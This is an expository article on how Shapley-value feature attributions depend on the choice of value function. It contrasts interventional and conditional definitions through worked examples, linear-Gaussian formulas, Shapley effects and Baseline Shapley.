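# True to the model or true to the data: choosing the value function for Shapley explanations

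## How Shapley values divide a prediction among features

The Shapley value is a rule from cooperative game theory for dividing a joint payoff among the players who produced it. Lloyd Shapley published it in 1953, and machine-learning researchers later adopted it to explain the predictions of models too complicated to interpret directly. The players are then the features of a single input, such as an applicant's income, age and debts, and the payoff is the model's prediction. Each feature receives a share of the prediction, called its attribution. Computing these shares requires a definition of what the model predicts when only some of the features are known. Two definitions are common. They agree when the features are statistically independent but can explain the same prediction differently when features are correlated, and researchers have argued since 2019 over which to use.

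### The formula

A lender's model $f$ uses $M$ features of a loan applicant to predict the probability of default. For one applicant, with feature values $x = (x_1, \dots, x_M)$, the model predicts 0.30, while its average prediction over all applicants is 0.10. The applicant wants to know what accounts for the 0.20 difference.

Suppose three features become known one at a time. Income might move the expected prediction from 0.10 to 0.16, debt from 0.16 to 0.27, and age from 0.27 to 0.30. These steps would generally differ in another order, because a feature added late may provide little information beyond the earlier ones, or may matter only in combination with them. A feature's Shapley value is the average of its steps over every order.

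Write $v(S)$ for the prediction when only the features in the set $S$ are known. Such a set is a coalition, and the rule $v$ that gives each coalition its number is the value function. The attribution of feature $i$ is then

$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{M!}\sum_{R}\left[v(S_i^R \cup \{i\}) - v(S_i^R)\right],$$

where $R$ runs over the $M!$ possible orders of arrival and $S_i^R$ is the set of features that arrive before $i$ in order $R$. Chen, Covert and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions*, illustrate the rule with a company whose profit depends on which employees turn up that day: each employee's pay is the average amount by which profit rises when that employee joins the others.

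Many orders put the same coalition ahead of feature $i$, so one can group them and sum over coalitions instead:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(M-|S|-1)!}{M!}\left[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\right],$$

with $N$ the full set of features. The fraction is just the share of orders in which exactly the members of $S$ come before $i$. With three features, the step from knowing nothing has weight 1/3, the steps from each of the two single-feature coalitions have weight 1/6, and the step that completes the set has weight 1/3. The number of coalitions doubles with every added feature, which is why practical methods sample them or exploit the structure of the model.

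The resulting attributions have four properties. Efficiency means that they add up to $v(N) - v(\emptyset)$, which is 0.20 for the loan applicant. Symmetry means that two features that add the same amount to every coalition receive the same attribution. The null-player property, which many papers call "dummy", gives zero to a feature that adds nothing to any coalition. Linearity means that the attributions for a weighted sum of games are the same weighted sum of the attributions for each game. No other rule has all four properties. Sobolev's *Shapley value*, an entry in the Encyclopedia of Mathematics, derives the same formula from three axioms, because its version of efficiency already implies that null players receive zero.

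These are all conditions on $v$. None of them mentions the model $f$, and most of the later disagreement comes from that gap.

### Why the formula needs a value function

A credit model takes $M$ numbers and returns a score, and its output is undefined when the income field is empty. A lender therefore can't observe the score with only some of the features present, the way an employer can observe the profit on a day when half the staff stay home. Machine learning models are, as Chen and colleagues put it, not coalitional games by default, so someone has to construct a game from the model before computing Shapley values.

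One way to define $v(S)$ is to train a separate model on every subset of the features and use the prediction of the model that has only $S$. An older method for linear regression does this. It needs up to $2^M$ models, though, and Chen and colleagues object that the extra models did not make the decision, so the result hardly counts as an explanation of it. Another way is to replace the absent features with values from a single reference input, or baseline, such as a vector of zeros or of averages, but choosing the baseline is a problem. The two most common constructions keep the original model and average its output over many possible values of the absent features. They differ in where those values come from.

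The interventional value function is

$$v(S) = \mathbb{E}\left[f(x_S, X_{\text{rest}})\right].$$

The known features keep the applicant's values $x_S$. The absent features take values from their joint distribution in the population, regardless of the known values. To estimate the model's expected output, we take a sample of past applicants, replace their values for the features in $S$ with the present applicant's, run the model on each modified record and average the outputs. This breaks any correlation between the known and absent features but preserves correlations among the absent ones.

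The conditional value function is

$$v(S) = \mathbb{E}\left[f(X) \mid X_S = x_S\right].$$

The conditional function draws the absent features from their distribution given the known ones. In principle, one can do this by averaging the model's output over past applicants who match the present one on every feature in $S$. But exact matches soon run out because, in an example from Chen and colleagues, very few people are exactly 5.879 feet tall. So in practice the conditional function, unlike the interventional one, needs a further model of how the features depend on one another.

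The interventional and conditional value functions both average $f(x_S, x_{\text{rest}})$, but the interventional function weights it by $p(x_{\text{rest}})$ and the conditional function by $p(x_{\text{rest}} \mid x_S)$. If the features are independent, these densities are equal and so are the attributions. Even if the features are correlated, both functions give the average prediction $\mathbb{E}[f(X)]$ when no features are known and $f(x)$ when all of them are. The attributions therefore always sum to the same total, $f(x) - \mathbb{E}[f(X)]$, and the two functions can differ only for coalitions that contain some but not all of the features.

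Suppose a health model uses body mass index but ignores weight, and we know a patient's weight but not their body mass index. The conditional function averages predictions only over body mass index values that are plausible for that weight, so learning the weight shifts the expected prediction and weight earns some credit. The interventional function averages over body mass index values from the whole population, whatever the weight, so learning the weight does not change the expected prediction.

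In their survey of attribution methods, *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) describe the value function as often the most consequential modelling choice in Shapley-based attribution. Users of a software package may make this choice without noticing.

### Names for the two functions

Both value functions go by several names. The conditional function is also called "observational", or "on-manifold" because it uses only combinations of values that occur in the data. Sundararajan and Najmi (2020), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, call its attributions "Conditional Expectations Shapley", or CES. The interventional function is also called "marginal" or "off-manifold". They call its attributions "Random Baseline Shapley", because averaging over the population amounts to computing attributions against randomly chosen baselines and taking the mean.

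Several of these terms are easy to misread. "Interventional" refers to changing the number that goes into the program, with no claim about what would follow if the applicant's actual income changed, so Chen and colleagues prefer "marginal". But "marginal" can also confuse readers, because game theorists call the step $v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)$ a "marginal contribution" under either value function. In a third construction, each absent feature takes its value separately from its own one-variable distribution, which removes even the correlations among absent features. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* calls this "product of marginals", whereas *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) calls it "joint-marginal", which a reader could easily take to mean the ordinary interventional function. When a paper's terminology is unclear, readers can check its formula for $v(S)$.

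### The copied coin

*Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) gives the smallest example of the disagreement, with only two features. Let $x_1$ be a fair coin flip, 0 or 1, and let $x_2$ always equal $x_1$. The model is $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1$, so it ignores the second feature. When both features are 1, the prediction is 1, while the average prediction is 1/2. The disagreement is over how to split the remaining 1/2 between the two features.

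| Known features | Interventional $v$ | Conditional $v$ |
|---|---|---|
| none | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| $x_1$ only | 1 | 1 |
| $x_2$ only | 1/2 | 1 |
| both | 1 | 1 |

The functions differ in one cell, where only $x_2 = 1$ is known. The two coins always match, so the conditional function sets $x_1$ to 1 as well, and the expected prediction is 1. The interventional function treats $x_1$ as a fresh toss and averages $f(1,1) = 1$ and $f(0,1) = 0$ to get 1/2. This average requires evaluating the model at $(0,1)$, an input that never occurs.

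There are two orders of arrival. Under the interventional function, $x_1$ adds 1/2 whether it comes first or second and $x_2$ adds nothing either way, so the attributions are $(1/2, 0)$. Under the conditional function whichever feature comes first adds the full 1/2 and leaves nothing for the other. Each comes first in half of the orders, and the attributions are $(1/4, 1/4)$. (With both coins at 0 the signs flip: $(-1/2, 0)$ against $(-1/4, -1/4)$.)

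The conditional answer satisfies the null-player property even though the model does not use $x_2$, whose value never changes the output when $x_1$ is held fixed. The property concerns $v$, and $x_2$ is not a null player in the conditional game because it adds 1/2 to the empty coalition. The two features are interchangeable in that game, so symmetry requires them to share equally. Each answer satisfies all of Shapley's conditions for its own game.

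Ruling out the conditional answer takes an extra requirement that a feature the model does not use must receive zero. Sundararajan and Najmi call this requirement Dummy, and Janzing and colleagues adopt a version called Sensitivity. Whether to accept it depends on what the number is meant to measure. The 1/4 for $x_2$ will mislead someone who wants to know which inputs would alter the output if changed, since changing $x_2$ alone has no effect. But knowing $x_2$ is enough to know the output, so a zero may be just as misleading to someone who wants to know which features carry information about it.

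### How the dispute began

Researchers were already using Shapley values to explain predictions before anyone framed the choice of value function as one between being true to the model and being true to the data. According to Sundararajan and Najmi, the earlier papers mostly assumed that features were independent or substituted an artificial distribution in which they were. When features are independent, both options give the same Shapley values.

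The trouble started with the paper that made the method popular. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, introduced SHAP, short for SHapley Additive exPlanations, and defined its values through the conditional expectation $\mathbb{E}[f(z) \mid z_S]$. Because this is hard to compute, they offered a chain of simplifications:

$$\mathbb{E}[f(z) \mid z_S] = \mathbb{E}_{z_{\text{rest}} \mid z_S}[f(z)] \approx \mathbb{E}_{z_{\text{rest}}}[f(z)] \approx f\left(z_S, \mathbb{E}[z_{\text{rest}}]\right).$$

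The first approximation assumes independent features and the second assumes a linear model. The expression between the two approximation signs is the interventional value function. Kernel SHAP, the paper's general-purpose algorithm, estimated that expression, so users got interventional attributions from a method defined conditionally. The paper also proved that only one attribution method satisfies a short list of desirable properties, but the proof assumes a given way of representing absent features, so it doesn't show which way is right.

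Two years later the approximation drew opposite reactions. Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019), in *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent*, aimed to estimate the conditional definition and treated the independence assumption as an error to fix. They warned that this error could produce badly wrong explanations even for a simple linear model. They kept the part of Kernel SHAP that solves for the attributions and replaced the part that estimates $v(S)$ with methods that respect dependence. Janzing and colleagues answered that the approximation was conceptually right and the definition wrong, and they wrote partly to stop others from "improving" SHAP in this way. They argued from a causal reading of what it means to set an input. Sundararajan and Najmi, whose paper was circulating in the same year, complained that the game can be built in so many ways that the uniqueness theorem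 no longer singles out one method.

Aas and colleagues judge the accuracy of their estimates by how close they are to the conditional values, so better estimates give someone who rejects that target no reason to change their mind. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) proposed that the choice depends on the application, with interventional attributions used when the model itself is the object of interest and conditional ones when the model is a means of learning about the world that produced the data. Lundberg and Lee were two of the paper's four authors.

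The choice between the conditional and interventional functions is still open, and "SHAP value" can mean either unless a formula is given. Gnasso (2026), in *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance*, develops confidence intervals for the conditional version but acknowledges that the choice is "not a settled matter" and that the two functions measure different things. Usage has meanwhile shifted towards the interventional function. Recent releases of TreeSHAP, a popular implementation for tree-based models, use it by default, according to Gnasso. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) cites Lundberg and Lee's 2017 paper as the source of the interventional function, although that paper introduced it only as an approximation. *Feature Attribution in Directed Acyclic Graphs Using Edge Intervention* (2026) keeps the older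 reading, presenting the off-manifold (interventional) value as a simplified form of the on-manifold (conditional) one.

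## How correlation separates the two attributions in a linear model

The copied coin is an extreme case, because its two features are identical. Linear models with normally distributed (Gaussian) features cover the range between independence and perfect correlation. Both attributions then have exact formulas, which show how far apart they are at any given correlation. The model is

$$f(x) = b_0 + b_1x_1 + \dots + b_Mx_M,$$

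and $\mu_i$ is the population mean of feature $i$.

### The interventional attribution

Under the interventional value function, each known feature contributes $b_ix_i$ to the prediction and each absent feature contributes $b_i\mu_i$ on average:

$$v(S) = b_0 + \sum_{i \in S} b_ix_i + \sum_{i \notin S} b_i\mu_i.$$

When feature $i$ joins a coalition, only its own term changes, from $b_i\mu_i$ to $b_ix_i$. The step is the same whichever features came earlier, so averaging over the orders leaves it unchanged:

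$$\phi_i = b_i(x_i - \mu_i).$$

Suppose a credit model adds 0.02 to an applicant's risk score for every missed payment. If the population averages two missed payments, an applicant with five gets an attribution of 0.06 for missed payments. The attribution is the same whether or not people who miss payments also tend to have low incomes.

Aas and colleagues proved this formula for independent features, where the two value functions agree. In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen and colleagues note that the interventional function gives the same attributions even when the features are correlated. The derivation uses nothing about the distribution except the mean of each feature.

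### The conditional attribution and the transfer term

For the conditional function, take two Gaussian features with mean 0, variance 1 and correlation $r$, and set $b_0 = 0$. If we know $x_1$, the expected value of the other feature is $rx_1$, and if we know $x_2$, the expected value of the first is $rx_2$. Because the model is linear, its expected output is simply its output at these expected values. That gives all four coalition values:

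| Known features | Interventional $v$ | Conditional $v$ |
|---|---|---|
| none | $0$ | $0$ |
| $x_1$ only | $b_1x_1$ | $b_1x_1 + rb_2x_1$ |
| $x_2$ only | $b_2x_2$ | $b_2x_2 + rb_1x_2$ |
| both | $b_1x_1 + b_2x_2$ | $b_1x_1 + b_2x_2$ |

If feature 1 arrives first, its conditional step is $b_1x_1 + rb_2x_1$. If it arrives second, its step is $b_1x_1 - rb_1x_2$. The average of the two is its attribution, and the same calculation for feature 2 gives the mirror image:

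$$\phi_1 = b_1x_1 + \frac{r}{2}(b_2x_1 - b_1x_2), \qquad \phi_2 = b_2x_2 + \frac{r}{2}(b_1x_2 - b_2x_1).$$

The leading terms are the interventional attributions. The terms in $r$ are equal and opposite, so they cancel in the sum and only transfer credit from one feature to the other. Feature 1 gains half of $rb_2x_1$, the contribution we would expect from feature 2 after seeing only $x_1$, and loses half of $rb_1x_2$, the part of its own contribution that we could have predicted from $x_2$.

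Let $b = (2, 3)$, $r = 0.8$ and $x = (1, 1)$, so that the prediction is 5. The interventional attributions are 2 and 3. Under the conditional function, the expected prediction is 4.4 given $x_1$ alone and 4.6 given $x_2$ alone. Features 1 and 2 therefore contribute 4.4 and 0.6 when feature 1 comes first, and 0.4 and 4.6 when feature 2 comes first. Averaging over the two orders gives conditional attributions of 2.4 and 2.6, which shifts 0.4 from feature 2 to feature 1 relative to the interventional attributions.

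Van de Wiel, Goedhart and colleagues (2026), in *How important are the genes to explain the outcome*, derive the same formula for a model with one gene and one measure of disease state. They also consider allowing only the order in which the gene comes first, on the assumption that the gene influences the disease. With the numbers above, the conditional attributions then become 4.4 and 0.6. In this model, the gene's attribution is its total effect in the sense of mediation analysis, a standard method for separating direct effects from those that run through another variable. The interventional attributions stay at 2 and 3 under any order. The conditional attributions therefore depend on a second choice, how to weight the two orders, and Shapley's formula weights them equally.

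For features in their original units, the formula holds if $x_i$ is the number of standard deviations from the mean and $b_i$ is the coefficient times the standard deviation.

### The transfer in special cases

When $b_2 = 0$, the model's output depends only on $x_1$. Feature 2's interventional attribution is then zero, but its conditional attribution is $\frac{r}{2}b_1x_2$. With $b_1 = 2$, $r = 0.8$ and $x = (1, 1)$, the conditional attributions are 1.2 for feature 1 and 0.8 for feature 2. For the same $b_1$ and $r$, feature 2's conditional attribution is zero when $x_2$ is average and negative when $x_2$ is below average.

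Chen and colleagues showed the effect using health records from 25,535 Americans. They trained a linear model to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference, leaving out body mass index. When they added body mass index to the list of features to explain, it still received credit under conditional attribution, and the other features' shares shrank. Adding it changed the explanation without changing the model or any of its predictions. In the two-feature example, $x_1$ receives 2 if it is the only feature on the list and 1.2 if $x_2$ is there too.

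As $r$ approaches 1, knowing either feature becomes as good as knowing both. At $x = (1, 1)$, both conditional attributions approach $(b_1 + b_2)/2$, which depends only on the sum of the coefficients. In the main example, the coefficients are 2 and 3, so both attributions approach 2.5.

Correlation evens out the credit only for inputs that fit the correlation. Take $x = (1, -1)$, still with $b = (2, 3)$ and $r = 0.8$. Among people with $x_1 = 1$, the other feature averages 0.8 with a standard deviation of 0.6, so a value of $-1$ lies three standard deviations below that average. The prediction is $-1$, and the interventional attributions are 2 and $-3$. The conditional ones are 4 and $-5$, which are further apart. Knowing $x_1 = 1$ raises the expected prediction to 4.4, and 2.4 of that rise comes from expecting a high $x_2$. Learning that $x_2$ is $-1$ then lowers the prediction by 5.4, which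 includes losing that 2.4.

The transfer is also zero, despite the correlation, at inputs where $b_2x_1 = b_1x_2$. At $x = (2, 3)$, for example, both value functions give attributions of 4 and 9. With Gaussian features and nonzero coefficients, the attributions agree at every input only if $r = 0$.

### More than two features

With more features, the conditional function needs the expected values of all the absent features given all the known ones. For Gaussian features with covariance matrix $\Sigma$, these are

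$$\mathbb{E}[X_{\text{rest}} \mid x_S] = \mu_{\text{rest}} + \Sigma_{\text{rest},S}\,\Sigma_{S,S}^{-1}(x_S - \mu_S).$$

The inverse matrix prevents double counting when the known features contain overlapping information. Aas and colleagues show that, for a linear model, $v(S)$ is the model's output with these expected values in place of the absent features. This requires no simulation, but it does require inverting one matrix for every coalition. The resulting formulas are not very illuminating. Van de Wiel and colleagues derive them exactly for three features, and even then each attribution depends on the values of all three features and on ratios of correlations.

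Computing attributions for many people this way would mean going through all $2^M$ coalitions again for each person. Chen and colleagues avoid this by noticing that the conditional mean is a linear function of $x$, with weights that depend only on $\Sigma$. One can average the weights over the orders of arrival before seeing any input. Their formula has one matrix that multiplies $x$ and another that multiplies $\mu$. Since the second is the negative of the first, it simplifies to

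$$\phi_i = b\,T_i\,(x - \mu),$$

where $b$ is the row of coefficients and $T_i$ is a fixed matrix for feature $i$. With two standardised features,

$$T_1 = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -r/2 \\ r/2 & 0 \end{pmatrix},$$

and multiplying out gives the earlier formula for $\phi_1$. The interventional version has the same 1 in the corner and zeros elsewhere.

Computing the matrices for all $M$ features takes on the order of $M^3 2^M$ operations, about a million for ten features and eight billion for twenty. After that, each new explanation takes only a few multiplications. For larger problems, Chen and colleagues estimate the matrices from a random sample of coalitions, a step that took six hours on a laptop for their gene-expression data.

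More recent work has made full enumeration faster. Aanes (2025), in *Fast approximate estimation of conditional Shapley values when using a linear explainer*, estimates $v(S)$ by regressing the model's predictions on the features in $S$, and fits the regressions for all subsets jointly. In one case study, this approach fitted over two million regressions within minutes. The comparable method in *shapr* (2025), a software package for conditional Shapley values, fits them separately and took hours on problems that Aanes's methods finished in minutes or seconds. Apart from sampling error, these regressions recover the conditional function exactly if the model is linear and the features are Gaussian. In other settings they give a linear approximation.

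Chen and colleagues also ran a small simulation to show how correlation affects both the attributions and the difficulty of estimating them. The model was $f(x) = x_1 + 2x_2 + 3x_3$, the features were Gaussian with mean zero, and the input was $(1, 1, 1)$. They compared independent features with two correlated patterns, one in which only $x_2$ and $x_3$ were correlated and one in which all three pairs were. For a correlation of 0.8, the conditional-mean formula gives these exact attributions:

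| Correlated features | $\phi_1$ | $\phi_2$ | $\phi_3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| $x_2$ and $x_3$ | 1 | 2.4 | 2.6 |
| all three pairs | 1.84 | 2.00 | 2.16 |

The middle row is the earlier two-feature example with an unrelated feature added. In a linear model, credit moves only among correlated features, so $x_1$ keeps its attribution of 1. When all three features are correlated, their attributions move towards the average of 2. The interventional attributions are 1, 2 and 3 in every row.

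The researchers estimated the conditional attributions from a limited number of sampled coalitions, repeated this 20 times and measured how much the estimates varied. The estimates did not vary when the features were independent, and they converged more slowly as the correlation rose. The two-feature example shows why, because a feature's step when it arrives first differs from its step when it arrives second by $r(b_2x_1 + b_1x_2)$. This difference is zero for independent features, so a single order gives the exact answer. At $r = 0.8$ and $x = (1, 1)$ the difference is 4, so an estimate from a few orders depends heavily on which orders are sampled.

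### Explaining variance instead of one prediction

One can also ask which features make the model's predictions vary across the population. Statisticians asked this about regression models and computer simulations before anyone used SHAP. Owen and Prieur (2016), in *On Shapley value for measuring importance of dependent inputs*, define the value of a coalition as the variance that its features explain:

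$$v(S) = \operatorname{Var}\left(\mathbb{E}[f(X) \mid X_S]\right).$$

The Shapley values of this game, known as Shapley effects, add up to the total variance of the predictions. Many papers report them as percentages of that total. Regression analysts have split $R^2$, the proportion of variance a regression explains, among the predictors in the same way since 1980.

For two standardised Gaussian features the coalition values are $(b_1 + rb_2)^2$, $(b_2 + rb_1)^2$ and, for both together, $b_1^2 + b_2^2 + 2rb_1b_2$. Iooss and Prieur (2017), in *Shapley effects for sensitivity analysis with correlated inputs*, work out the result, which one can arrange as

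$$\text{effect}_1 = b_1^2 + rb_1b_2 + \frac{r^2}{2}(b_2^2 - b_1^2).$$

Feature 1 gets its own variance, half of the covariance term and a transfer that again cancels out the other feature's transfer. With $b = (2, 3)$ and $r = 0.8$, the effects are 10.4 and 12.2 out of a total of 22.6, or 46 and 54 per cent. Without correlation, they would be 31 and 69 per cent. Feature 2 still receives a share of $r^2/2$ even if the model ignores it, which is 32 per cent at $r = 0.8$.

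Owen and Prieur give a formula for any number of Gaussian features that depends only on the coefficients and the covariance matrix, so ordinary matrix operations are enough to compute it. *Gaussian linear approximation for the estimation of the Shapley effects* (2020) explains that outside the Gaussian linear case, one generally has to estimate the explained variances from data, for instance by comparing each point with its nearest neighbours.

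Shapley effects describe the whole population, so they do not depend on any individual's values $x$. They cannot be negative, because learning another feature never reduces the variance explained. An attribution for one prediction can have either sign, and in the linear model it averages to zero over the population. The variance of $\mathbb{E}[f(X) \mid X_S]$ equals its covariance with $f(X)$, and Shapley values are linear in $v$, so a feature's Shapley effect is the covariance, across the population, between its conditional attribution and the prediction. A large effect means that the feature's attributions tend to be high where the predictions are high.

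The same covariance for the interventional attribution is $b_1^2 + rb_1b_2$, without the transfer, and it can be negative. With $b = (2, 3)$ and $r = -0.8$, it is $-0.8$ for feature 1, whereas the Shapley effect is $+0.8$. A high value of $x_1$ raises the prediction directly but usually comes with a low value of $x_2$, which lowers it by more. Owen and Prieur regard negative importance as a conceptual defect, since a feature the model ignores would then rank above one it uses. This objection is reasonable for a measure of explained variance but weaker for an attribution of a single prediction, where a negative number means only that the feature lowered the output.

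### Non-Gaussian features and nonlinear models

The Gaussian assumption enters the two-feature derivation only through the conditional means. For a linear model and any joint distribution, write $m_2(x_1)$ for the mean of feature 2 given $x_1$ and $m_1(x_2)$ for the mean of feature 1 given $x_2$. The transfer to feature 1 is then

$$\frac{1}{2}\left[b_2\left(m_2(x_1) - \mu_2\right) - b_1\left(m_1(x_2) - \mu_1\right)\right].$$

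The Gaussian formulas still hold if both conditional means are straight lines. Owen and Prieur give an example with uniformly distributed features whose Shapley effects have exactly the Gaussian form. In their example with exponentially distributed features, the conditional mean is a curve, and the effects are slightly more equal than the correlation alone would imply.

The two attributions can differ even when the features are uncorrelated. *RelShap* (2026) considers a linear model in which $x_1$ determines $x_2$ but several values of $x_1$ lead to the same $x_2$. Half of the credit for $x_2$, $\frac{b_2}{2}(x_2 - \mu_2)$, then moves to $x_1$, and nothing moves back. The calculation treats $x_2$ as carrying no information about $x_1$, because the method does not assume that the mapping is known. A fully conditional calculation would average over the values of $x_1$ compatible with $x_2$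 and might move some credit back to $x_2$. But the result is exact if, for example, $x_2 = x_1^2$ and $x_1$ is symmetric around zero, since $x_2$ does not reveal the sign of $x_1$. The two features are then uncorrelated, yet the attributions differ. Under any distribution, a linear model gives the same attributions at every input if the known features never change the expected values of the absent ones. For an arbitrary model, independence between the features guarantees agreement.

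Using a Gaussian formula on non-Gaussian data can introduce new errors. Aas and colleagues tested this with three features, comparing several estimates with the true conditional values. When the features were Gaussian and the model linear, the original Kernel SHAP, which estimates the interventional function, did worse than every alternative once the correlation exceeded 0.05, and the Gaussian method was generally best. When the features came from two separate clusters, the Gaussian method did worse than methods that give nearby data points more weight, especially if the clusters were far apart. In that experiment, $x_1$ and $x_2$ were positively correlated within each cluster, but the cluster with the higher $x_1$ had the lower $x_2$. With the clusters far enough apart, a single Gaussian fitted to all the data therefore has a negative correlation between $x_1$ and $x_2$, which is wrong for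 points inside either cluster. The results were largely the same when the researchers replaced the linear model with boosted decision trees trained on a step-shaped relationship.

With a nonlinear model the conditional means are generally not enough, because the average output can differ from the output at the average input. A feature's share can also rise and then fall as correlation increases. Owen and Prieur study $f(x) = e^{b_1x_1 + b_2x_2}$ with standardised Gaussian features. For $b = (2, 1)$, their formula gives feature 1 about 68 per cent of the variance at $r = 0$, 73 per cent at $r = 0.8$ and 50 per cent at $r = 1$. In the linear model with the same coefficients, its share falls steadily, from 80 per cent to 57 and then 50 at the same correlations.

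If features interact, correlation can change the share of a feature that is independent of all the others. Iooss and Prieur analyse $f(x) = x_1 + x_2x_3$, where $x_1$ and $x_3$ have correlation $r$ and $x_2$ is independent of both. With unit variances, the Shapley effect of $x_2$ is $\frac{1}{2} + \frac{r^2}{6}$, which grows as the correlation strengthens. Knowing $x_1$ gives some information about $x_3$, which makes $x_2$ more useful for predicting the product $x_2x_3$.

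The interventional attribution now depends on correlation too. For $f(x) = x_1x_2$ with two standardised Gaussian features with correlation $r$, the average prediction is $r$, and the interventional function gives each feature $\frac{1}{2}(x_1x_2 - r)$. The conditional function adds $\frac{r}{2}(x_1^2 - x_2^2)$ to feature 1's attribution and subtracts the same amount from feature 2's. At $x = (2, 1)$ and $r = 0.8$, the interventional attributions are 0.6 each, while the conditional ones are 1.8 and $-0.6$. Feature 2 is therefore credited with raising the prediction under the interventional function and with lowering it under the conditional one.

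## Baselines, background data and the many Shapley values

Shapley's uniqueness theorem gives one set of attributions for each value function, so several methods can each be the unique solution for their own game and still disagree about the same prediction. Researchers often cite uniqueness as a reason to trust Shapley explanations, but Sundararajan and Najmi conclude that it is meaningless as an argument for any one method.

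They also found a gap in Lundberg and Lee's version of the theorem, which treats the symmetry condition as redundant. A rule that always adds the features in one fixed order and credits each with the resulting change in value meets the remaining conditions but isn't Shapley's rule. Suppose a model multiplies three binary features that are rarely 1, and all three equal 1 for the input being explained. The fixed-order rule gives almost all the credit to the last feature in the order, whereas Shapley's formula gives each feature a third.

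### Properties of the game and of the model

Shapley's conditions concern the game $v$, but people who read an attribution usually care about the model $f$. Sundararajan and Najmi restate the conditions as properties of $f$ and look for cases where conditional attributions violate them. Two of their examples use the same table, in which $\epsilon$ is a tiny probability and the top row is the input to explain.

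| Probability | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | $g = x_2^2$ | $h = x_1$ | $g + h$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\epsilon$ | 5 | 5 | 25 | 5 | 30 |
| $(1-\epsilon)/2$ | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| $(1-\epsilon)/2$ | 1 | 2 | 4 | 1 | 5 |

Model $g$ ignores $x_1$. Its average output is about 2.5, so the prediction of 25 leaves a difference of 22.5 to divide between the features. Knowing that either feature equals 5 identifies the top row, so the conditional function gives 25 once either feature is known. Each feature therefore gets 11.25, even though the model doesn't use $x_1$. This violates Dummy, the requirement that unused features receive zero. The interventional function gives the whole 22.5 to $x_2$.

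The second example shows a failure of linearity. When $g$ is explained as a function of $x_2$ alone, $x_2$ receives 22.5. Model $h$ does not contain $x_2$, so linearity requires $x_2$ to receive 22.5 in $g + h$ as well. But the conditional function divides the sum's difference of 26.5 equally, giving each feature 13.25. Sundararajan and Najmi also found large failures of linearity on real data, with an ensemble of only two shallow decision trees.

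This second failure is less damaging than it looks, because it depends on changing the list of features between models. If both features stay on the list, $x_2$ receives 11.25 for $g$ and 2 for $h$, which add up to 13.25. The conditional expectation of a sum is the sum of the conditional expectations, so conditional attributions are linear in the model if the list and the distribution stay fixed. The example is another consequence of crediting unused features, like the health model whose explanation changed when researchers added body mass index to the list.

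In a third example, the model $f = 100x_1 + x_2$ uses both features, and the inputs $(1,1)$, $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$ are equally likely. At $(1,0)$, the conditional attribution of $x_2$ is about 16.1. Raising $x_2$ to 1 increases the model's output but lowers the attribution of $x_2$ to about $-7.9$. This happens because $x_2 = 0$ occurs only with $x_1 = 1$, which adds 100 to the output, so observing $x_2 = 0$ raises the expected output. Someone who took the attributions as a description of the model might conclude that increasing $x_2$ lowers its output.

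Sundararajan and Najmi checked the Dummy result on a dataset with ten features for each of 442 diabetes patients. They used the lasso, which sets weak coefficients to zero, to fit a linear model predicting how far the disease would progress in a year. The model kept body mass index, blood pressure and one blood serum measurement. The other seven features had no effect on any prediction, but their conditional attributions were not zero.

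They worry that when an audit requires a protected feature to play no role, a conditional attribution could lead the auditor to think that a compliant model uses it. Merrick and Taly (2019), in *The Explanation Game*, describe the opposite mistake. In their example, a moving company's model hires every man and no women. Men make up 90 per cent of applicants, and all the good lifters are men. For a man who lifts well, the prediction is 1 and the average is 0.9. The conditional function divides the 0.1 difference equally between being male and lifting well, so a model that uses only sex appears to use lifting ability too. The interventional function gives the whole 0.1 to being male.

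### When every value is unique

Estimating the conditional function from exact matches in the data can fail badly when features are continuous. Sundararajan and Najmi consider a person who shares no exact value with anyone else in the data. Once one feature is known, the only match is the person being explained, so the estimate equals $f(x)$. In each ordering, the first feature therefore gets the entire difference between $f(x)$ and the average prediction, and the others get nothing. Each feature comes first equally often, so all features receive the same attribution.

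If a patient's prediction is 200, the average prediction is 150 and there are ten features, each feature gets 5, however the model uses it. In the diabetes data some patients do share values, so the attributions differ between features, but adding a tiny amount of noise to the measurements would remove the matches and make all ten attributions identical.

A natural fix is to count people as matching if their values are close. Sundararajan and Najmi tried tolerances of 0.1 and 0.2 standard deviations and got different attributions from each, with no obvious way to choose the tolerance. The problem comes from estimating the conditional function from raw data, not from the function itself. The Gaussian and nearest-neighbour estimators of Aas and colleagues avoid the collapse into equal shares by making assumptions about the distribution, but different assumptions give different attributions.

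### A uniqueness result for one baseline

Sundararajan and Najmi's own proposal, Baseline Shapley, avoids distributions altogether. It compares the input $x$ with a single baseline $x'$ and takes every absent feature from the baseline:

$$v(S) = f(x_S, x'_{\text{rest}}).$$

The attributions add up to $f(x) - f(x')$. A feature gets zero if the model doesn't use it or if its value is the same in the input and the baseline, since replacing its value then doesn't change the output.

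They prove that this is the only method with a set of properties that all concern the model itself. These include Linearity, Dummy and Symmetry, with Symmetry now meaning that two features get equal attributions if they are interchangeable in the model and have equal values in both the input and the baseline. They also include two new properties. Affine Scale Invariance means that a change of units, such as from Celsius to Fahrenheit, doesn't change the attributions. Demand Monotonicity means that if the model's output never decreases as a feature increases, raising that feature's value never lowers its attribution.

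The proof reduces the problem to one that economists had already solved, namely how to divide a cost among people according to how much each demands. Shifting and flipping the features moves the baseline to zero and makes the input non-negative. The proof then writes the model as the difference between two functions that never decrease, and treats each as a cost to share. A 1999 theorem by Eric Friedman and Hervé Moulin determines the shares.

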